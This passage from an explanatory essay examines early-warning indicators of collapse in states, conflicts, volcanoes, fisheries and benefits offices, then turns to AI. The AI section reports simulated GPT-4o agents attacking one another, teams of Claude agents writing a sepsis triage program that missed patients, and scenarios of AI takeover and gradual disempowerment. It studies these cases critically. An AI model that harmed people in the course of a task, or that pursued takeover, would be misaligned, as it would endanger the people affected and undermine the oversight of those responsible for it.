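In Zuni, at least, the apparent warning sign may have been the start of the change itself. Settlement sizes became more varied because the first large villages appeared while most others stayed small, and everyone went on to move into large villages. The evidence about institutions has a similar timing problem. Buildings that admitted only a few people made up 47 per cent of Zuni's communal structures from 1225 to 1275, and 49 per cent of Mesa Verde's from 1225 to 1260. Zuni's share fell to zero only in the next period, when the reorganisation was already under way. Inclusive institutions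 may therefore have been a result of the successful change as much as its cause, and two regions are too few to settle the question.

### Do states age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of collapse rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk did not depend on age, so an empire that had lasted 200 years was no more likely to end in the next year than one that had lasted 20. Possible reasons for the rise include environmental damage, inequality and a growing administrative burden like the one Schunck and colleagues simulated.

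The result depends on what counts as the end of a state. The main dataset, MOROS, uses dates that historians commonly accept. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an ending can be a full collapse, a change of dynasty after a coup, or a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Constantinople fell to crusaders in 1204 and to the Ottomans in 1453, and Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) suggests that both could count as endings. A stricter version of the data requires a loss of independence lasting more than 25 years, according to CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts it. A second database, Seshat, gave a similar pattern, but it is not independent evidence because Kemp used it as a source for MOROS.

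Leaving short-lived states out of the data could also make young states look safer than they were. MOROS includes only states whose institutions did not rely on the ruler's charisma, which may exclude realms that fell apart when their founder died. Suppose every state has a constant 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year, but the data omit half of those that ended within 50 years. The measured risk in those years would be about 0.27 per cent a year, so risk would appear to roughly double with age. Such omissions could more easily explain a rise in risk over the first few decades than one lasting two centuries.

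Other populations show different patterns. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African political systems, found that in some countries the risk started high, fell, and later rose again. Research on Italian, Spanish and French firms, cited in *The mortality of companies*, found lifespans close to what a constant risk would produce. Age is therefore not a reliable indicator across institutions. Even in premodern states, it could show only that the risk had risen, not which decade would be the last.

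### Forecasts built on institutions

Political scientists have had more success by comparing countries than by looking for slowing recovery within one. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and co-authors published a model that distinguished countries about to experience civil war or the collapse of democracy from those that stayed stable. It covered 1955 to 2003 and was more than 80 per cent accurate two years ahead. It used only four kinds of information: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. Regime type was the most powerful predictor, and partial democracies split between hostile factions were at greatest risk.

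Even with an accuracy of 80 per cent, most warnings will be false when the event is rare. Suppose instability begins in three of 160 countries in a given year, and the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable countries. It would flag 2.4 of the three on average, but also about 31 of the 157 that stay stable, so about one warning in 14 would be right. That is still nearly four times the success rate of picking countries at random. A warning could justify sending more diplomats or monitoring a country more closely, but not evacuating it.

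Because regimes and infant mortality change slowly, such a model flags many of the same countries year after year. It is better at showing where instability is likely than when it will start. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, is designed to be more specific. It publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for map squares about 55 kilometres wide.

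At that scale the base rate is lower still. If fighting kills people in one square in 100 in a given month, a forecast of peace everywhere is 99 per cent accurate but useless, because it misses all the violence. Recent violence is also by far the best predictor of more violence, so a system can score well by forecasting that existing wars will continue. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting war in previously peaceful places the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. Anyone using these forecasts for prevention should therefore ask for their record on new conflicts alone.

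Despite these limits, users can check the forecasts against every country, including those that stay peaceful. Researchers cannot yet test slowing recovery as a warning sign in societies this way. Sobkowicz accepts that early-warning indicators for science as an institution "do not yet exist" and that researchers will have to build and validate them.

### How societies differ from lakes

People rewrite the rules of an organisation or a state over the course of a long record, whereas the chemistry of algal growth in a lake stays the same. Rasmussen notes that US regulators typically took six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, while the technology changed faster. The benefits office would need 14 years of monthly data in each window, so a window could span several sets of rules, each with its own normal level of error.

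Comparing many cases could make up for short records, but the cases have to be alike. The yeast experiment had dozens of nearly identical populations. Pooling hundreds of states gives a larger sample, but it mixes city-based kingdoms with vast empires and coups with conquests. Biologists also agree on when a yeast population has died out, whereas deciding when a state has ended is partly a matter of judgement. Some people may welcome a state's end, since many premodern states were predatory and very unequal.

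Finally, people can act on purpose. Leaders can bring factions together or divide them, opponents can choose the moment when a government is weakest, and engineers can loosen the coupling of a system that would otherwise be dangerous. If the benefits office starts waiting two weeks before it stops a payment, it becomes safer even if its caseworkers make as many mistakes as before. A warning threshold based on its error rate before the delay was introduced will then need to change.

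## What happens when people act on a warning

Even a reliable indicator is useless unless somebody acts on it. Acting has drawbacks, and whether they are worth accepting depends on how likely failure is after the warning.

### From a warning to a decision

Suppose a crisis has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any quarter. An indicator gives a warning before 80 per cent of crises, but also in 10 per cent of quarters without a crisis. Over 1,000 quarters there would be about 10 crises, and the indicator would give a warning before 8 of them. It would also give 99 false alarms in the 990 calm quarters. Only 8 of the 107 warnings, or about 7.5 per cent, would come before a crisis.

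Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule, the cost-loss rule, to decide whether such a warning justifies action:

act if p > C/L

Acting on a warning is justified when p > C/L, where p is the chance of a crisis given the warning, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent. The chance must be above 5 per cent to justify a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss, and above 20 per cent for one that costs a fifth. A warning that puts the chance between those two figures therefore justifies only the cheaper precaution.

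The rule assumes that the action prevents the whole loss, takes effect in time and costs the same whether or not a crisis was coming. If the action prevents only a share e of the loss, the condition becomes p > C/(eL). A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss and prevents half of it is justified only if the chance of a crisis is above 10 per cent, so it is no longer worth taking. The rule also assumes that only the average outcome matters. An organisation that could not survive one crisis may sensibly act on a smaller chance.

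When there is no warning, the chance of a crisis falls to about 0.2 per cent. The indicator can therefore change the decision only if C/L is between 0.2 and 7.5 per cent. If C/L is lower, the precaution is always worth taking. Du Plessis and colleagues make this point about an action that costs nothing, for which any warning would be superfluous. If C/L is higher, this indicator can never justify the precaution.

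With a loss of 100 and a precaution that costs 5, the average costs per quarter are:

| Policy | Average cost per quarter |
|---|---|
| Never act | 1.00 |
| Always act | 5.00 |
| Act on every warning | 0.74 |
| Act only before real crises (perfect foresight) | 0.05 |

Acting on every warning saves about a quarter of the cost of never acting, even though 12 warnings in 13 are false.

### Where to set the trigger

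Lowering the trigger for a warning catches more crises but causes more false alarms. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, weighed this trade-off for five volcanoes, using machine-learning forecasts based on seismic records. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption in 2019 killed 22 people, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions causes a $20 million loss. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, eight times as much as a false alarm.

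If people had taken precautions whenever the forecast probability passed 0.6, total costs over the period studied would have been 36 per cent lower than if they had never acted. The best trigger was between about 0.85 and 0.90, but nobody could have known that in advance. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, losses would have been about 90 per cent lower despite 40 false alarms. An alarm there only means closing hiking trails for a while, a small disruption compared with the deaths it could prevent.

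The Ontake figure is based on a single eruption and assumes that hikers would have respected all 40 closures. The savings are also measured against never acting. Tourists could instead be kept off Whakaari permanently, so forecasts are worth having there only if acting on them also does better than permanent closure.

### When no alarm encourages risk

In the cost-loss rule, the danger does not depend on what the manager does. In a fishery it does, because a larger catch brings the stock closer to collapse. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), model this situation in five steps:

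1. A manager chooses how much to catch without knowing the limit beyond which the stock will collapse.
2. The catch puts the stock under stress, and the stock collapses if the catch is above the limit.
3. If the stock survives, a scientific agency observes it and calculates an indicator that rises as the limit gets closer.
4. The agency sends a warning if the indicator is above a trigger value.
5. The manager revises their estimate of the limit and chooses the next catch.

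In the model, a warning system makes the manager's early choices more cautious. If no warning comes, the manager infers that the limit is probably far away and takes more risk. The total risk of collapse can be higher than it would have been without the system.

An invented fishery shows how this can happen. It will operate for ten years, and a catch of 100 tonnes a year is certainly safe. The manager is considering one larger catch. There is a 30 per cent chance that the limit is just above 100 tonnes, close enough for the indicator to give a warning while the catch is 100. There is a 20 per cent chance that the limit is further away, where the indicator cannot yet detect it, but still below the larger catch. Otherwise the larger catch is safe. A collapse ends fishing at once, and that year's catch is lost too. A manager who wants the largest expected total catch would choose as follows:

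| Larger catch | Without a warning system | With a warning system |
|---|---|---|
| 180 tonnes | Stay at 100. Risk of collapse 0%, expected total 1,000 tonnes | Start at 100, then 180 if no warning comes. Risk 20%, expected total 1,180 tonnes |
| 250 tonnes | Start at 250. Risk 50%, expected total 1,250 tonnes | Start at 100, then 250 if no warning comes. Risk 20%, expected total 1,495 tonnes |

When the larger catch is 250 tonnes, the warning system makes the manager more cautious at first, because a year at 100 tonnes shows whether the limit is close. When the larger catch is 180 tonnes, a manager without the system would never risk it. With the system, if no warning comes, the chance of collapse at 180 tonnes falls from 50 to 29 per cent, and the risk becomes worth taking. The system raises the expected catch in both cases, but whether it makes collapse less likely depends on what the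 manager would have done without it.

The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the indicator reliably detects a nearby limit. If it did so only half the time and the manager trusted it completely, the risk of collapse in the 180-tonne case would be 35 per cent rather than 20 per cent.

The agency can reduce the risk by lowering the trigger. Suppose a lower trigger would also reveal the more distant limit, but give a false alarm in three out of five cases where 180 tonnes was safe. The risk of collapse would fall from 20 per cent to zero, and the expected total catch from 1,180 to 1,144 tonnes. According to a summary by the University of Augsburg, where Diekert works, the trigger should always lie between the value that brings the largest economic gain and the one that reduces risk the most. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning systems*, add that the best design depends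 on the size of the damage and on attitudes to risk. If a town depended on this fishery, removing a 20 per cent risk of collapse would be well worth giving up 36 tonnes of expected catch.

The effect can go either way in other models too. In *Quickest Detection of Ecological Regimes for Natural Resource Management* (2020), a company that expects to detect a harmful change may extract a resource more aggressively or more cautiously, depending on the market and the environment. All of these results come from theory rather than observation of real managers. Diekert's model also assumes that the manager's own actions determine whether the system tips, which is less true of a bank supervisor or a ministry.

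### When a group has to respond

If many people share the cost of acting, each may wait for the others to pay. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this with 240 people in groups of six. Each person received $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of the money they had kept.

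Some groups knew the threshold exactly, while others knew only a range. Halfway through the game, some of those with a range received a warning that narrowed it:

| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| Narrowed to between $108 and $132 | 70% |

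There were only ten groups in each condition, so the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance (P = 0.179). But the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game (P = 0.002), and the vaguer one did not. Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten reached $132 ($22 per player), the amount that guaranteed safety.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a follow-up with 750 people. Halfway through, some groups were warned that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. These groups contributed more than unwarned groups, but the researchers conclude that such a warning may still not be enough to avoid the newly revealed threshold. The late timing made the task hard. A group of five that had contributed 60 tokens by then needed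 90 more, and the rules allowed it to add at most 100.

These results come from students playing for small sums and may not apply to governments, but they suggest that a warning has to be precise to change how a group behaves. The forecasts in earlier sections were rarely precise. For example, the likely dates for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation spanned almost a century.

### Predictions that change the outcome

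A forecast that people act on can change the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and co-authors named this "performative prediction" in 2020. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor publishes the chance of a banking crisis in the coming year. Without a forecast, the chance is 40 per cent. Each percentage point in the published forecast f leads banks to take precautions that lower the chance by half a point, so the true chance is 40 − f/2 per cent.

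If the supervisor publishes a forecast of 40 per cent, the true chance falls to 20 per cent, half the forecast. If the supervisor then publishes 20 per cent the next year, banks relax and the true chance rises to 30 per cent. If the supervisor keeps setting each year's forecast to the previous year's true chance, the forecasts approach 26.7 per cent, the only forecast that matches the true chance it produces. If banks reacted so strongly that each extra point in the forecast lowered the true chance by more than one point, the corrections would grow larger each year.

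Publishing the inaccurate forecast of 40 per cent led to a lower chance of crisis than publishing the accurate one of 26.7 per cent. Judging the supervisor on accuracy alone would therefore reward the less safe forecast. Deliberate exaggeration would not solve this, because banks would eventually stop believing the forecasts.

A warning can also cause the failure it predicts. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers withdraw at once. In September 2007, news that the Bank of England would give emergency support to the mortgage lender Northern Rock set off the first run on a British bank in about 140 years. The run ended after the government guaranteed the deposits. A supervisor who expects a run should therefore have a guarantee ready before giving a public warning, or warn the bank privately.

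People's reactions can also keep a system close to danger. *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems* describes a model based on social and ecological data from old-growth forests in Oregon. In the model, people become complacent when the forest seems safe and respond quickly when it is threatened, which keeps the forest near the point of collapse. A review, *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, reports that human behaviour can also weaken the usual warning signals. In many of the models it covers, signals from the social system predicted a shift much better than signals from the environment.

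### When the indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If managers at the benefits office start rewarding caseworkers for catching planted errors, the caseworkers may learn to recognise planted files. They could go from catching 80 per cent of both planted and real errors to catching 95 per cent of planted errors but only 70 per cent of real ones. The indicator would improve while claimants became worse off.

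A trigger also gives people a reason to adjust what they report. If an office loses its AI tool whenever its catch rate drops below 80 per cent, staff at an office with a rate of 79 per cent will be tempted to recount. A regulator can look for this in the distribution of results. If 14 offices report between 80 and 82 per cent and only one reports between 78 and 80, some of the 14 have probably adjusted their figures. Having somebody unaffected by the trigger do the measuring helps, as does changing the planted files often.

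### Prevented disasters and false alarms

Successful action can make a good indicator look useless. Take the indicator from the start of this section and suppose that people act on all 107 warnings and that the action always works. They prevent the eight crises that the indicator caught, but not the two that it missed. The record would then contain 107 warnings that no crisis followed and two crises that came without warning, so anyone who looked only at this record would scrap the indicator.

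The yeast and drone experiments avoided this problem because nobody tried to rescue the failing cases. Outside a laboratory, evaluators can compare similar places where people did and did not act. They can also look for evidence of danger that doesn't depend on the outcome. If a benefits office cuts its caseload after a warning, an inspector could sample files from the week before and count the errors that had gone unnoticed.

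Many people worry that false alarms will make the public ignore later warnings. Ardid and colleagues recommend more cautious triggers only if authorities can keep the public's trust and compliance, but their cost model does not test whether they can. Mengesha (2026) also argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, but offers no data on how much.

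Evidence from natural disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. They adjusted for several other differences between these places, but remaining differences may explain the correlation. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little effect on decisions to evacuate.

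One possible explanation is that tornado warnings are frequent and leave people only minutes to check them, while people can follow a hurricane on the news for days. If so, explaining a false alarm may matter as much as avoiding it. Even partial fatigue can do harm. In the earlier example, the precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss is no longer worthwhile if a weaker response means it prevents less than about two-thirds of the loss.

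### Who pays and who decides

The cost-loss rule treats the cost and the loss as if they fell on the same person. Suppose a company would have to pay 5 to prevent a loss of 100, but only 10 of that loss would fall on the company. For society, C/L is 5 per cent, so a warning that means a 7.5 per cent chance of crisis justifies action. For the company, C/L is 50 per cent, so the same warning does not justify action. Liability could close this gap, but only if it made the company bear at least about two-thirds of the loss. Mengesha sees the same conflict in AI, where a developer that slows its work or narrows a release bears the cost, while the benefits are spread across society.

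Officials can have the opposite bias. An official who would be blamed for a missed eruption, but would lose nothing by closing other people's businesses, has a reason to act on every alarm. Closures at Whakaari mainly affect tour operators, while an evacuation at Copahue, on the border between Chile and Argentina, means moving families and their livestock. If the authority paid compensation from its own budget, officials would take these burdens into account and people would be more willing to comply.

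Forecasters can estimate the probability of an eruption, p, but the value of the loss, L, is partly a political judgement. Ardid and colleagues note that New Zealand values a life at $2.7 million in such calculations and the United States at $12.5 million. If a $0.5 million evacuation would save one life in an eruption, the ratio of cost to loss, C/L, is 18.5 per cent by New Zealand's figure and 4 per cent by the American one. A 7.5 per cent chance of eruption would therefore justify the evacuation in the United States but not in New Zealand. An elected government has a better claim to make that judgement than a volcanologist or a company.

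### Fixed triggers and discretion

Acting on a warning has certain and immediate downsides, while the crisis will probably not happen. If 12 warnings in 13 are false, a manager who judges each one separately can nearly always find a reason to think that this one is false too. Agreeing on the trigger and the action beforehand makes it harder to put off acting. It also saves time, which is essential when a cascade takes seconds, as in the Iberian blackout.

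With fixed triggers, other organisations also know what to expect. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they will do if certain events occur. They could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha argues that companies tend to resist such commitments because these reveal trade-offs and limit managers' freedom. The registry is only a proposal, but Dutch flood planners already use a related approach. According to *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise*, the Dutch Delta Programme monitors signals including how often storm surge barriers close and how much sand the coast needs. Such an adaptive plan sets out in advance which signals should lead to a policy change or more research.

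Discretion can help because the best threshold for acting on a warning can change. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) compared indicators in a simulated ocean. Salinity in the northern part of the model worked as well as a specially designed indicator when the analyst could use the best threshold for each moment, but much worse with a fixed threshold. The designed indicator worked almost equally well either way, so it is worth testing separately how an indicator performs with a fixed threshold. A manager may also know something the indicator does not reflect, such as that a software update last week changed how the office records errors.

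The two approaches can work together if small, reversible steps are automatic and larger ones require a decision. In the benefits office, a monthly catch rate below 80 per cent could automatically reduce each caseworker's load by a tenth. The manager would then have a week to decide whether to suspend the AI tool, and would have to give written reasons for keeping it. If the manager gave the same reason three months in a row, an auditor could check whether it was still true.

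## Groups of AI agents and growing dependence on AI

A trigger gives early warning only if the system it monitors weakens before failing. Nobody has a long record of a system built around modern AI, so researchers have looked for this weakening in simulations, in short experiments with AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) and in equations describing how people lose skills.

### A simulated community

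In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community called CIVA. Its 25 residents are agents that run on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Each resident needs about one unit of resources a day and starts with enough for about a week. Three factories together produce at most 25 units a day, and each divides its output equally among its workers. Residents can send messages, change factories, give resources away, spend resources to create a new resident, or attack another resident. A successful attack removes the victim and gives its resources to the attacker.

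The researchers changed the agents' values by adding instructions to their prompts. An agent that rejects benevolence, for example, reads that it acts "with indifference toward others' needs". The prevalence of a value is the probability that an agent receives the instruction. The main outcome is the average population over a run of T days, relative to the starting population N₀:

nAUP = (1/T) Σ N_t/N₀

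A 100-day run scores 0.5 if 25 residents survive for 50 days and then all die. A steady decline from 25 to zero scores about the same, so the score shows how badly a community did but not whether it collapsed suddenly.

Zhang and colleagues tested prevalences of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. They report abrupt changes in the score near 25 per cent for agents that reject benevolence and near 75 per cent for agents that value power. The pattern is less clear in their appendix, where the change for benevolence is nearer 50 per cent and the score for power is already close to zero at 50 per cent.

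This part of the study used only 15 agents and three runs at each level, so chance could easily produce an abrupt change. Suppose a run scores 1 if the community survives and 0.2 if it collapses, and the chance of collapse rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two levels. The true average falls by 0.16, but with three runs there is a 23 per cent chance that the measured average falls by more than 0.5. The researchers also kept prevalence fixed during each run rather than raising it slowly until a community collapsed and then lowering it again, which would have tested for hysteresis.

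A second experiment gives better evidence of two lasting states. The researchers started communities with between 3 and 33 residents and estimated how the population tended to change at each size. This gave an upper stable population and a threshold below which the community tended to die out. The distance between them is the same margin as in the cubic equation. With half the agents under each instruction, the results were:

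| Instruction | Margin (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied time for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 days |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 days |
| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 days |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 days |

Communities with smaller margins have higher autocorrelation, as the theory predicts, but the sizes of the differences are less convincing. Each estimate rests on 5,320 pairs of successive days, so by the standard-error formula used earlier, the rise from 0.985 to 0.989 is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the rise from 0.985 to 0.993 is about 2.8. The runs lasted 50 or 100 days, which is too short to observe a halving time of 99 days properly. The calculation also subtracted an average population rather than a trend, so the figures partly reflect how quickly each community grew or shrank from its starting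 size.

No one used autocorrelation to predict a collapse either. Zhang and colleagues calculated it only for runs that did not collapse, and compared one set of instructions with another. Researchers could test whether it predicts collapse by calculating it from the first 30 days of every run and checking whether it was higher in the communities that later died out.

Similar patterns appeared with a model from the French company Mistral, and benevolence had the same effect in communities of 100 agents. But the study used only one invented world, which the researchers designed to put cooperation under stress. Its rules let selfish agents kill their neighbours, and the main outcome is the number of survivors. Zhang and colleagues warn that the thresholds depend on the model, and GPT-4o is now more than two years old. The study shows that a group of AI agents can have something like a basin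 of attraction, but it gives no threshold that a company could apply to its own agents.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Companies mostly want agents to work together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

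In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, running each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

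With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the two other models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company could not have predicted how a team would do on one task from the model's general ability or its result on the other task.

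Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and so less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points.

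Another AI model labelled these behaviours. It had to support each label with a quotation, but it was given each run's result beforehand, which could have influenced its labels. In the news task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a team that missed more sepsis cases spent less on treatment.

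The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and also have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models in the sepsis task.

All of this can happen without a tipping point. It resembles the ferry accident Rasmussen analysed, in which nobody could see how separate decisions combined. A possible structural indicator is whether somebody both tests the whole product and has the authority to change it.

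### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams at least shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the agents share a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user.

In one setting, 4 to 16 agents acting for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. The coordinators achieved 64 per cent with Opus and 32 per cent with Sonnet. As teams of Sonnet agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent, so the average number that acted fell from about 2.6 to about 1.6. However, the large teams faced different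 scenarios, so size may not be the only reason.

The remedies depended on the setting:

- **Computing budget.** Adding a team lead improved results at every team size.
- **Full clinic.** Agents had to find room for urgent patients. Clearer instructions, such as not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.
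- **Group orders and bookings.** An agent often completed the order before it had read the others' messages. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a software check that made it read them first, and 73 per cent then honoured the user's request. A plain rerun achieved 46 per cent, and letting only a lead complete the order achieved 47 per cent.

More communication did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, probably because the shared patient notes already contained much of the information they needed.

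Agents can also fail because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents that saw the same record had to split up between options to complete eight jobs. When each agent also saw a different number, groups running on Google's Gemini completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.50 when everyone saw the same number. The total number of requests for the main option hardly changed, but the different numbers spread out the agents' choices, which tended to be the same when the number was shared. Services that rely on one model may need a similar way to avoid all making the same choice at once.

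### Dependence as a slow driver

AI can also make the people who work with it less capable, even when it works perfectly. If caseworkers in the benefits office let the tool make more and more of their judgements, results may stay good while the office becomes less able to manage without it. Dependence would then be a slow driver, and an outage or faulty update could be the shock that reveals it.

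Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two variables. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

In the first equation, people gain skill by practising on the tasks they keep, and lose it as they delegate. The small number ε lets them relearn a skill they have completely lost. In the second equation, K is the AI's ability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The baseline settings are α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

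For any K below 1, the equations have two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and another in which they have no skill and delegate everything. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with random variation. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. The paradox in the title is that better AI destabilises the partnership.

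That threshold depends on people's initial skill and delegation as well as on the AI. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10 per cent of tasks. At K = 0.90, the square bracket is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, so delegation grows. If they had the same AI but began with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2 per cent, the bracket would be 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.015, so delegation would shrink and they would keep their skill.

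The model predicts that dependence is much harder to reverse than to enter. Once skill is zero and everybody delegates, the bracket equals γK + δ, which is positive even if K falls to zero. People would therefore keep using a worthless tool because everyone else does, which is hard to believe. In the model, recovery can start only if something, such as a rule or an outage, stops them delegating.

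Park and colleagues also conclude that recovery from a decade of delegation would take centuries, and in one place they estimate that going from no skill to half skill takes about 2,000 time units. Their equation gives about 92 units if people stop delegating completely, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Starting from a skill of 0.01, it takes 78 units, a figure that also appears in their paper. Under full delegation, the fall from 0.5 to 0.01 takes 130 units. At these settings, skill returns faster than it was lost, so the hard part is getting people to stop delegating.

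### What the data support

Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting from four earlier studies:

| Group | Observed result | Estimated forgetting rate, β |
|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% lower exam scores after four sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Doctors using AI in colonoscopies | 21% fall in detection of growths after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Drivers using satellite navigation | About 30% decline in spatial memory over three years | 0.01 per month |
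| Pilots using autopilot | 38% failed basic awareness tasks | 0.002 per month |

Each rate comes from a single result, so any model with one adjustable rate would fit that result. The results also measure different things. The students scored lower than a comparison group, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. The pilots' figure is the share of pilots who failed, but Park and colleagues treat it as a 38 per cent loss of skill.

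Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the equation accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But they used internet access as a proxy for delegation, and each round tested different pupils. The pandemic, new curricula and social change could also have affected the scores. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states.

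They suggest watching measures of skill for critical slowing down, but in their equations delegation is the variable that recovers more slowly as K rises. Near full skill, a temporary rise in delegation fades at a rate of γ(1 − K), so it halves in about 3 units of time at K = 0.5 and 14 at K = 0.90. Skill recovers at a rate of about 0.05 whatever K is. The benefits office would do better to record how long caseworkers continue to rely more on the tool after a busy week, and to test directly how well they work without it.

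People might instead use the time AI saves to become good at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a second skill. Total skill rose slightly above its starting level when AI could do only one of the two tasks, but both skills collapsed when AI could do both tasks.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some researchers apply the same reasoning to whole societies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more intelligent than people. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up and weaken society's resilience until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

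The two hypotheses imply different prospects for warning, because a decisive event resembles a single large shock, while an accumulative collapse resembles the cubic equation with a slowly falling a. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations reinforce one another. The scenario has no measured x or a, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later work. Lost skill is one of the few possible slow drivers of such a collapse that researchers could measure now.

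Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe include feedbacks that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the decline, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. In the cubic equation, this means keeping the reinforcing term x and dropping the balancing term −x³. Jedlička relies mainly on historical comparisons, which show that societies have often redirected a technology but not that they would do so in time. Jedlička also expects the reaction itself to be disruptive, since people may respond to the prospect of powerful AI before it arrives.

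*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) answers this objection by arguing that AI could weaken the balancing feedbacks themselves. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have less need of its citizens' work and less reason to listen to them. This is a prediction, but part of it can be checked on a small scale. In the benefits office, appeals correct mistakes only if the people who hear them can judge a case without the tool. If they rely on the same tool as the caseworkers, fewer appeals could succeed while the number of wrong decisions rises.

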